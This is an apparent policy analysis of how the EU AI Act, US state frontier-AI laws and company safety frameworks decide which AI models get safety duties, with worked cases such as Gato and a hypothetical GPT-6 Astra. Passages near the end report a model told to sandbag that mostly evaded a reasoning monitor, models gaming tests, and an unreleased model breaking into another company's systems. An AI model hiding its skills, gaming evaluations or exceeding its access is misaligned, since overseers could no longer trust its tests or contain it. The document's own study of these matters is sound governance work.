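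The compute figure is based on a recital, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act. The recital associates significant generality with models that have at least a billion parameters and were trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, in which the correct answers come from the data itself, as when a model learns to predict the next word. The Commission considers 10^23 FLOP typical for training a model of that size on a large amount of data. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, a billion-parameter model would reach that figure after about 17 trillion tokens.

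Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, shows that the Commission first proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP. It raised the threshold after deciding that its smaller example models, which academics and non-profits had trained purely for research, did not represent the models the Act was meant to cover. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported at the time that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above even the higher threshold, and possibly another 126.

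The criterion has exceptions. A model above the threshold is not general-purpose if it can competently do only a narrow set of tasks, and a model below it is general-purpose if it is unusually versatile. These exceptions depend on the undefined words that the criterion was supposed to replace. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) points out that "significant generality" still has no definition, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel expects litigation over which models are general enough. The guidelines don't bind the courts, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The Commission may use benchmarks in future, which would bring the EU closer to the official test suite that Moës proposed while the Act was being drafted.

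The duties at this first step are mostly about paperwork. As the European Commission explains in its questions and answers, a developer has to:

- keep technical documentation for regulators
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content
- appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere.

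Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from the documentation and representative requirements, but they must still provide the copyright policy and the summary. Because these duties are light, wrongly classifying a model as general-purpose does little harm, so a low threshold is easier to defend than it would be if it triggered expensive safety testing.

### Why language counts and chess does not

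The Commission singled out language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. In its view, no other modality gives a model such a wide range of abilities. It also included image and video generators, which usually have fewer uses, because they can produce many kinds of content on request.

The guidelines illustrate the definition's limits with several narrow models, each trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold. Models that play chess or video games, or forecast the weather, fail the output test. Models that transcribe speech, read text aloud or compose songs from lyrics pass it because they produce language. The Commission still excludes them if they can do nothing else competently.

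The Commission treats models that sharpen images or fill in damaged parts as meeting the criterion because they generate images, although the criterion mentions only text-to-image and text-to-video. The inconsistency doesn't affect the classification of these models, which are too narrow to be general-purpose anyway, but it might matter for a versatile image editor that takes no text.

### Gato, a robot and a transcriber

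Gato can generate text, which is the right kind of output, but its training took about 3.7 × 10^21 FLOP. This is about 1/27 of the threshold and would have been too little even under the draft. Gato has enough parameters, 1.18 billion compared with the recital's billion, but it falls short because it trained on only about 1/32 of the 17 trillion tokens that the threshold implies for a billion-parameter model.

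Only the exception for unusually versatile models could therefore bring Gato into the category. A lawyer could cite the 604 tasks in its favor, as well as the recital, since Gato has enough parameters and learned much as a language model does. The Commission's examples weigh against including it. They describe "playing chess or video games" as a narrow set of tasks, so Gato's 79 Atari tasks would count as only part of one activity. Another example is a sound-effects model whose speech doesn't stay consistent through a brief conversation. The Commission would exclude that model if it did nothing competently except sound effects, so Gato's rudimentary chat would probably count for little.

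Gato was probably not a general-purpose model under the Act, and the research exemption would have covered it anyway because DeepMind never released it. A successor with ten times the parameters and three times the data would have used about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP and met the criterion, even if it was poor at conversation. Its developer would have had to argue that it was too narrow to count as general-purpose.

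A robot model trained with 10^24 FLOP might be able to cook, clean and assemble furniture but output only motor commands. It would fail the output test, as the chess program does, but it wouldn't be narrow. The versatility exception could cover it, though the Commission's reason for favouring language is a reason to doubt that.

The answer may also depend on how the company built the robot model. The Commission treats any further development of a model after its main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. If the company had started with its own language model and trained it further to control a robot, as many developers now do, the result would arguably still be the original general-purpose model. If it had trained a network from scratch to control an identical robot, it would have a much stronger case that the network falls outside the category.

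The robot's physical dangers fall under other rules. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the AI Act, moved machinery into a group of products that have their own safety laws. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI safety components to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. This division makes sense because a robot that can crush someone's hand is a concern for a machinery inspector however many jobs it can do. It would work less well if the robot could also do skilled laboratory work for someone making a weapon, because machinery rules mainly deal with accidents.

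The simplest case is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that only transcribes speech. It meets the criterion, but the Commission excludes it as narrow. More training compute would not change this, because the presumption of systemic risk applies only to models that are already general-purpose.

| Model | Training compute | Meets the EU criterion? | Likely EU status | Frontier model in California? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
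| Gato, if DeepMind had released it | 3.7 × 10^21 | no | probably not general-purpose | no |
| Versatile robot, motor commands only | 10^24 | no | uncertain | no |
| Speech transcriber | 10^24 | yes | not general-purpose | no |
| Chatbot | 10^24 | yes | general-purpose | no |
| Larger chatbot | 2 × 10^26 | yes | general-purpose, presumed systemic risk | yes |

### The second step: systemic risk

A general-purpose model has "systemic risk" under the AI Act if its capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in total meets this condition. The Commission, acting on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

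The developer must then test the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and assess and reduce its risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware from theft and misuse. The open-source exemptions no longer apply.

Much of the procedure takes place before anyone can test the finished model. A developer should estimate the model's training compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and report the figure to two significant digits. If the estimate is lower, the developer has to keep checking, because later training counts towards the total.

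A developer can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission, but it has to supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results. It cannot argue that its safeguards make a highly capable model safe, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way of managing systemic risk, not as a reason to deny that the risk exists. The extra duties continue while the Commission decides and end if it accepts the argument, but the developer has to notify it again if the facts change substantially. If the Commission has designated a model because of its capabilities, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months but must give new reasons.

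This arrangement avoids a weakness of OpenAI's 2025 contract with Microsoft, under which the expert panel had nothing to verify unless OpenAI declared AGI. If a developer fails to notify the Commission of a model above the EU threshold, the Commission can classify the model anyway and fine the developer.

Companies that modify somebody else's model are much less likely to have duties. The European Commission treats them as providers of a general-purpose model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, that is about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP, more than three times what a new model needs to meet the criterion. The rule spares thousands of small firms pointless paperwork. But fine-tuning can add a skill with very little compute, as the robot arm and humanoid experiments showed, so a firm that added a dangerous skill would normally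 be far below this limit.

### What changed in Europe in 2026

The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, did not change the definition of a general-purpose model or the 10^25 threshold. But it gave the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, sole authority over many products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

Enforcement has changed more than the definitions. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Commission can also fine developers that refuse a request for information. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office expects to begin with technical discussions and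 use its formal powers if those fail. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The systemic-risk threshold may be out of date. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) noted in April that it reflects the technology of 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. It had put a review on its agenda, however. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that listed the compute threshold among the year's priorities. The Commission can change the number without a new act of parliament, though the European Parliament and the member states' governments can each object.

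Until it does, officials will have to rely more on the rebuttal procedure. The Commission says that "most advanced" does not refer to a fixed level of ability, so the standard rises as the best models improve, while the threshold stays at 10^25. A growing number of developers will therefore cross the threshold with models that are well behind the leaders. Each could reasonably contest the presumption, which would give officials more models to examine even though the threshold was meant to save them from examining every one.

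### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025 and has applied since January 2026. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a "foundation model" trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. A foundation model must be trained on broad data, designed for "generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The definition doesn't list modalities, so the robot model could qualify if it used a hundred times more compute and a court accepted varied movements as general output.

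Every developer of a frontier model must publish basic facts about it on release, such as its intended uses, languages and kinds of output. The developer must also report any critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

Developers with more than $500 million in revenue have heavier duties. They must publish and follow a safety framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risks, including the capability thresholds they use. They must also summarise these assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, a model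 must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape control.

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally required both 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs for a model to be covered, and that the final version adopts California's rule instead. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that revenue also replaced compute in the definition of a large developer, so fewer companies have the heavier duties. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

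Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, uses much the same definitions and thresholds as the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Its main addition is a yearly audit, which Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as an independent check on whether a large developer complies with the law. This is narrower than a check on whether the developer's models are dangerous.

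| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, some duties a year later |
| Independent audit | no | no | every year from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Main state bodies | Office of Emergency Services, attorney general | new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency, attorney general |

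The fines are small for companies of this size. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, a first violation could cost 0.2% of revenue, whereas EU fines can reach 3% of turnover.

The revenue condition exempts small companies from the heavier duties, but a company's revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. A start-up might raise $2 billion, spend $300 million on training a frontier model and have no customers yet. New York's original cost test would have made it a large developer. Under the final version it has only the lighter duties, although its model could be as capable as any on the market. Legislators may have thought such companies rare, since training at this scale usually costs more than a firm without revenue can raise. But investors have become much more willing to fund such firms, and regulators know least about a new company's first model.

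Two federal lawmakers, one from each party, have considered building on the audit idea. Their discussion draft of a "Great American AI Act" would have the federal government license and oversee the organisations that audit large frontier developers (DLA Piper, 2026). The duty would again apply to a class of developers, so nobody would have to declare that AGI had arrived. Virginia has told its officials to study whether a similar system would work there.

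### Compute as an early filter

Compute has a large advantage over the tests of ability in earlier definitions because a developer knows how much a model will use before training it. A benchmark can show that a model is dangerous only after someone has trained it, when a thief could already steal it. A developer has to reserve chips months ahead for a large training run, so it should expect to cross the threshold.

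The European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capability, but likes that it combines model size and the amount of training data in one figure that most developers can estimate easily. A small firm can work out in an afternoon that its model's training compute is a thousand times below a threshold. Testing the model on most human cognitive tasks would take much longer, and two testers might disagree about the result.

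Outsiders can check compute too, at least in principle. Anyone can estimate Gato's training compute from the figures DeepMind published, and the result is consistent with the number of chips used and the days of training. Companies now publish much less about their leading models, so a regulator would need the power to demand records. California asks its Department of Technology to consider these qualities when it reviews the law's definitions each year, starting by January 2027: whether developers can tell early if the law covers them, whether the test is simple, and whether other parties can verify the answer.

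A filter only selects models for closer review, so some false alarms are acceptable. Misses are more serious, because nobody reviews the models it misses. In the EU, the Commission can partly remedy this by designating models below the threshold. California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature, which would have to pass them.

### Whether the threshold should rise or fall

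Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Aguirre cites a rate for image recognition, where the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.5 each year. If language models improved at that rate, an ability that took 10^26 operations when California passed its law would take 10^25 about two and a half years later, in early 2028. A developer could then reproduce that ability without becoming a frontier developer in any of the three states.

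This suggests lowering the threshold over time, as Aguirre proposes, but the complaint that too many ordinary models now exceed the EU's threshold suggests raising it. The disagreement is about the threshold's purpose. If the law is meant to cover only the most advanced models at any given time, the threshold has to rise as companies train larger ones, but it has to fall if the law is meant to cover every model that can, for example, help someone make a pathogen, because that ability is still as dangerous when more advanced models exist.

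European and Californian lawmakers wrote definitions that aim to cover the most advanced models. The EU compares a model with the "most advanced" ones, and California's yearly review is supposed to keep its definition of "frontier model" up to date. California's definition of catastrophe is fixed at 50 people harmed or $1 billion in damage. The legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require more legislation. Covering the most advanced models is reasonable for unknown dangers, which will probably appear in those models first. Once a danger is known, it makes more sense to cover every model that poses it, but a compute threshold low enough to do that would eventually cover a huge number of harmless models.

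Distillation makes the problem worse. A developer trains a large "teacher" model and then trains a smaller "student" to imitate its answers, which can give the student much of the teacher's skill for far less compute. Suppose one company trains a teacher with 3 × 10^26 operations, and a different company collects the teacher's answers and uses them to train a student with 10^25. The second company's training is a tenth of the state threshold. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* shows that New York's law, as first signed, covered models made by large-scale training "or knowledge distillation". California's definition, which New York later followed, has no such clause. Dropping the clause made it easier to comply with both laws, but it also removed a sensible way to close a known gap.

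Neither the EU nor California counts the computing power used to run a model after training, although using more of it can also improve performance. GPT-5 solved some of METR's tasks only some of the time, so a user who let it retry and could recognise a correct answer would get more of them solved with the same training compute. Longer reasoning and teams of agents that check one another's work can have a similar effect. Aguirre's proposal includes a limit on operations per second in use as well as a limit on training, but the limit on use would be harder to apply because the developer often doesn't control the computers on which others run its model and cannot know before release how much computing power they will use.

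## Duties triggered by one dangerous skill

Training compute is only an indirect sign of danger. A developer can instead test a model for a particular dangerous skill, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and add safeguards once the skill reaches a stated level, called a capability threshold. The threshold depends only on depth in one field, so nobody has to decide whether the model is an AGI. The program that only designs nerve agents, which a count of tasks would miss, could therefore cross such a threshold.

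AI companies wrote the first capability thresholds for themselves. Their frameworks then became a foundation for the laws of California, New York and the EU, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Under California's law, whether a developer must publish such thresholds depends on compute and revenue, and the required safeguards then depend on the model's skills.

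### What the companies' frameworks cover

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect in July 2026. OpenAI was still applying the thresholds in its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* in September 2026. The table's row for Google DeepMind follows the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| Developer | Dangers with thresholds | Lowest threshold for biological or chemical weapons |
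|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | biological and chemical weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | significant help for people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage |
| OpenAI | biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, AI self-improvement | meaningful help for novices to create known severe threats |
| Google DeepMind | biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattack, harmful manipulation, AI research, misalignment | help for people with low to medium resources that adds to expected harm on a severe scale |

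None of these thresholds defines "significant", "meaningful" or "severe" numerically, so a model's classification depends heavily on the tests used. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four tests of whether the model could coach a novice through laboratory work, each with a pass mark based on experts' results. On 322 questions about virology experiments, Astra scored 56%. The pass mark was 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Astra passed two of the other three tests, but it passed one of those only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, which raised its score from 63% to 90%, above the pass mark of 80%. OpenAI decided to treat Astra as "High" in biology, the lower of its two levels. Astra passed none of the four harder tests for the upper level, "Critical".

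These marks resemble the percentile grades of Morris and colleagues, but using them doesn't require a definition of "most tasks". It is hard to judge whether a model that answers questions about failed experiments would help a novice get past such a failure in practice. OpenAI concedes that further laboratory studies with human participants could change its conclusion.

Anthropic publishes a written argument about its models' risks every three to six months instead of committing to particular tests, because it holds that nobody can yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the argument is good enough. Google DeepMind uses early-warning tests, which should raise an alert before a model reaches a threshold.

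The required safeguards depend on the danger. For the lower weapons threshold, Anthropic promises filters that are hard to trick, exemptions only for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and protection against theft of the model. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model that reaches its High threshold. For a model that reaches Critical, it also requires them during development, whether or not it plans a release, because someone could steal the model or the model could do damage by itself.

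### Where breadth and cost come back in

The thresholds for AI research are much broader. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold if it could replace the company's "entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost. Google DeepMind has a similar threshold for a model that could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a roughly comparable cost. Such a model would have to write programs, design experiments, interpret the results and judge which ideas are worth trying, so these thresholds test breadth within one profession.

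They are also economic tests, and like other such tests they depend on prices as well as ability. A model that costs six times as much as Anthropic's researchers would not qualify. If computing prices then fell by a fifth, the same model would cost 4.8 times as much and would qualify, even though its abilities had not changed.

A model can also cross Anthropic's threshold if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. Suppose in a normal year developers use 3 times as much compute and their methods become 3 times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. A year at double speed would bring two years of progress, a gain of 9 × 9 = 81, not 18. Someone would then have to estimate how much of that gain came from AI and how much from extra staff or chips.

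The threshold for automated AI research has been hard to define. Anthropic (2026) admitted in February that ruling out an earlier version of it took assessments "more subjective than we would like". In July it revised the wording again, to exclude cases where AI speeds up research but other causes slow it down by as much. Anthropic still keeps the threshold because automated research could quickly bring on every other danger. That seems a good reason to have it, but the threshold is now close to a definition of AGI limited to one employer's work.

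### From a test to a duty: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's cyber rating for GPT-6 Astra shows what a capability threshold can do in practice. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things:

- find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and develop working attacks on them, without human help
- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

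On August 7, 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that after a few days of tests it could not rule out this level for Astra, which was still in development. In response, it tightened security around the model, paused any work with Astra that fell short of the new standard, and began to monitor every use of Astra with tools. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. If an alert pointed to a serious breach, staff were expected to stop the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

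OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run for longer. The threshold was only one reason. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI would probably have tightened its training security after that regardless of Astra's score.

The firm decision came on September 1, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had a perfect score on a benchmark of known software flaws, but some of those flaws may have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from flaws that became public later. OpenAI's experts then tested Astra on a widely used browser and an operating system, both well defended. They supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks, after about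 41 hours for the official version of the browser and within 12 hours for the operating system.

Outside evidence was less clear at that point. Irregular, a security company, gave Astra 226 challenges on real software and hardware. The system card reports that Astra solved 38% of them, compared with 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* confirms that neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group. The Critical rating therefore rested mainly on work by OpenAI's own experts.

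Stronger outside evidence for OpenAI's rating arrived in December. SecurityWeek reported that both GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, beat the hardest cyber range of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI uses these simulated computer networks to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack by itself, which is close to the second condition for Critical.

Ranges like this are easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI has described its ranges as lacking active defenders, defensive software and penalties for setting off alerts. The result is good evidence that the models can carry out a long attack by themselves, but weaker evidence about what would happen to a company whose security staff were watching. The result also came three months after Astra's release, too late to have triggered the rating, though it could confirm it.

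OpenAI launched Astra on September 3 with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The declaration gave OpenAI no new duties, but the cyber rating had already delayed parts of Astra's development, and it limited the strongest cyber abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI also warned that its monitors would sometimes interrupt ordinary customers' legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

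### Gato and a biological design model

Gato meets none of these thresholds, so it would correctly have triggered no duties. It couldn't find a flaw in a browser, advise a novice on laboratory work or do any part of a researcher's job, and its 604 tasks don't count towards any of the three.

Some specialised biological models learn from DNA or protein sequences much as a language model learns from text, and do little besides predict or design new sequences. They can be far better at this than a general model. OpenAI compared Astra, a leading general model, with Ledidi, a free program for designing DNA, on 550 tasks. Each task, harmless in itself, was to design a sequence that particular proteins would bind to. Astra's designs won 11% of the comparisons, and OpenAI had set 90% as the level that would suggest a Critical skill. Another computer model judged the designs, with no laboratory test,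 which is one reason OpenAI is retiring the comparison.

Suppose that a model could design dangerous new pathogens better than any scientist, but could do nothing else. It would probably not cross the lower thresholds of Anthropic or OpenAI, because a novice with a design still has to make the pathogen. It fits OpenAI's Critical level well, because that level includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. Anthropic's upper threshold is harder to apply. It covers models that would let a well-funded team get from design to deployment without recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. The model would qualify if the team needed such a specialist only for design, but not if it also needed one to produce or spread the pathogen.

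A test for a dangerous skill only matters if someone has to run it. Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's framework each cover only the company's own models, while universities and small firms build many of the specialised ones. The EU's rules for general-purpose models and the state laws on frontier models do not cover these specialised models either. A model trained on DNA with 10^24 FLOP would exceed the EU's guide figure for compute, but it would not produce the kinds of output the EU's test requires, and it is too narrow to count as general-purpose. It would also fall short of California's thresholds for both compute and generality.

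The United States briefly had a rule that covered such models. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^23 operations mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its threshold for other models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The lower threshold would also have covered harmless protein models, though reporting is a light duty. Laws against biological weapons still apply to anyone who makes one, whatever software they use, but they don't require a model's developer to check what the model can do.

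### Dangers missing from the list

A trigger tied to listed skills does not cover a skill that nobody listed. The lists already differ. Anthropic's table has no row for cyberattack, so an Anthropic model with the same abilities as Astra would not cross a cyber threshold in that table. Anthropic could still restrict the model under its other policies, and it addresses in separate documents the legal definitions of catastrophe, which include some cyberattacks.

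Companies also remove dangers from their frameworks. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had a threshold for persuasion, but OpenAI dropped it in the 2025 version after deciding that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found that argument "entirely unpersuasive" and pointed out that the old Critical level described content that could convince almost anyone to act against their own beliefs. A model that could produce such content would be dangerous even if it had no skill in biology.

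One reply is that a list can include provisional entries. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes a second group of "research categories" for dangers that OpenAI doesn't yet know how to measure, such as a model copying itself or deliberately doing badly on tests. Legislators can add to the list too. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) to show regulators how it complies with California's law and the EU's code of practice. It includes risk tiers for "harmful manipulation", so something close to persuasion returned within about a year. Such additions help with dangers that somebody has thought of, but a general duty to investigate new models would still be needed for the rest.

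### Tests that understate a skill

OpenAI calls its test results a "lower bound". A better prompt, more time or some fine-tuning might bring out abilities that the testers missed, and a model trained to refuse dangerous questions can score poorly on questions it is able to answer. To account for this, OpenAI counts refusals as successes or tests a version of the model without that training.

A model that did badly on purpose would be harder to deal with. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried this. Astra was following instructions, so the experiments show only that it could hide a skill.

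Tests can also overstate a model's ability. On the benchmark of known flaws, Astra once failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one it remembered from its training. In a biology test that has since been withdrawn, some early versions of a model worked out how many correct answers to expect by reading the name of a setting that the testers had left visible.

The best reply is to shift the burden of proof, so that duties begin when the developer can no longer rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, as they did for Astra in August. Weak tests then lead to more false alarms and fewer misses. If duties begin only when a test shows that the model has crossed the threshold, every weakness in the test favours release. But the shift works only if developers are also suspicious of low scores, because a model that hid its ability well enough would appear to be below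 the threshold.

### Companies that set their own thresholds

The Dukakis Institute praised OpenAI for disclosing so much about Astra, but objected that OpenAI had defined the scale and its "Critical" threshold and had done the assessment itself. A company can also change the thresholds it sets. Anthropic's policy once included a commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without such safeguards. The 2026 version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not commit Anthropic to following the recommendations if other companies do not.

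OpenAI may also relax its framework's requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as AINews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reported in 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) shows that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework in August, between its first warning about Astra and the final rating.

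The companies' main defence is that one careful developer cannot make the world safe. Anthropic argues that if it paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Evidence on open models gives this some support. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's estimate that openly downloadable models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber skills, and users can easily remove their safeguards. AISI cautions that the estimate doesn't predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps. If they do, OpenAI's restrictions on Astra will have given defenders some months to repair their systems. That delay would be useful, but it is also an argument for thresholds that bind every developer, which no company can impose.

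A revision can also correct a threshold that was set too low. In 2024 Anthropic stopped treating early signs that a model could copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, because it decided that the original level didn't warrant them. If it was right, the change removed an unnecessary trigger. But outsiders can't easily tell such a correction from a convenient excuse when the same company sets the threshold, runs the test and pays for the safeguards.

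OpenAI applied the Critical threshold even when doing so was expensive. The 2025 AI Lab Watch critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had called that threshold "extremely high", and Astra reached it within about 17 months. But AI Lab Watch also complained that the framework did not state how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, and the Astra case has not settled that. OpenAI decided that the safeguards were sufficient, much as it had decided that the model was Critical. California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which makes it riskier for them to ignore a threshold, but they can still choose where to set it.

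### Ordinary skills in combination

A model might also become dangerous without crossing any single threshold. OpenAI's account of cyber misuse includes a user who splits an attack into steps that each look permissible and spreads them over several accounts and products. No one lists planning, patience or good programming as dangerous skills, but an attacker needs all three.

Thresholds that describe a whole task deal with part of this problem. A model that cannot plan or recover from mistakes will not get through a simulated network, however much it knows about software flaws, so a cyber range tests these abilities together. Astra's average success rate on Irregular's long attack scenarios was 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

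Combinations of skills are easier to miss when the skills are in different systems. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, asked a version of Astra without the usual refusals to rebuild specialised biological AI models from the papers that described them. Astra's copies reached 83% of the published performance, while GPT-5.6 Sol's reached 69%. A general model that is mediocre at biological design could therefore build or operate a narrow tool that is much better at it, and testing the two separately would understate what they can do together. Developers can check for this by giving the general model specialised tools during testing, as OpenAI did when it asked Astra to predict how a virus that infects bacteria would evolve.

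## Comparing the definitions as triggers for safety duties

A cyber threshold led OpenAI to tighten security around GPT-6 Astra almost four weeks before it announced the "AGI era", and the announcement added no duties. Choosing between such triggers requires deciding what a trigger should do.

### What a trigger should do

A trigger for a safety duty should meet at least five requirements:

- It should fire before the harm, because nobody can recall a stolen model or undo an epidemic.
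- It should track the danger. Duties on harmless systems use up money and inspectors that dangerous systems need.
- Outsiders should be able to check it, because a developer that alone knows it has crossed a line can keep quiet.
- It should be hard to game. A developer that can save millions of dollars by staying just under a line will look for ways to do so.
- The duty should grow with the risk, so that a wrong classification costs little when the evidence is weak.

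These requirements conflict because the measures closest to the harm become available last. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) sorts the quantities a law could measure into four groups: facts about the developer, such as its number of employees; the cost of training; the model's test results; and the model's effect on the world, such as its number of users. A developer can estimate training compute before the model exists, but it has test results only once it has a model and user numbers only once it releases one. Test results and user numbers therefore come too late for some duties, such as rules about training data.

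Early measures such as training compute are crude. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) points out that compute correlates imperfectly with a model's loss (its prediction error), loss with abilities, and abilities with risk. If each correlation were 0.8 and nothing else linked the four quantities, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51.

Outside checks matter most when companies classify themselves. The California report cites an earlier New York AI rule that let companies decide whether it covered them. When a company files nothing under such a rule, outsiders cannot tell whether it is exempt or ignoring the law.

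Compute thresholds are fairly hard to game. A developer that uses less compute to stay under one usually gets a weaker model, whereas adding an approval button to an AI agent takes almost no effort. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, a set of comments on the California report, name distilled models as a serious obstacle. They also want every threshold to include a way to update it, because an old threshold can cover harmless models while missing dangerous ones.

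### Five systems, six tests

No test gives a verdict without a pass mark. For the comparison below, the marks are:

- **Performance levels:** the median skilled adult's level on most non-physical tasks (Competent AGI)
- **Ability average:** 95% on the ten-ability test
- **Economic value:** better than people at most economically valuable work, as in OpenAI's Charter
- **Autonomy:** success, without help, at half of the jobs that take a skilled person a full day
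- **EU law:** the duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk
- **Dangerous skills:** any threshold in OpenAI's framework, assuming that somebody runs the tests

Gato and the leading models of late 2026 are real. The other three systems are invented, and each was trained with 10^24 FLOP. The biological model was trained on DNA, designs pathogens better than any scientist and does nothing else. The distilled model was trained on a leading model's answers. It is clearly worse than that model at most work but hacks well enough to reach OpenAI's High level. The robot model cooks, cleans and assembles furniture unsupervised, and its only output is motor commands.

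| System | Performance levels | Ability average | Economic value | Autonomy | EU law | Dangerous skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gato | silent | silent | silent | silent | silent | silent |
| Biological design model | silent | silent | silent | silent | silent | fires |
| Frontier model without a body | undecided | silent | undecided | fires | fires | fires |
| Small distilled model | silent | silent | silent | undecided | undecided | fires |
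| Capable robot model | silent | silent | silent | undecided | silent | silent |

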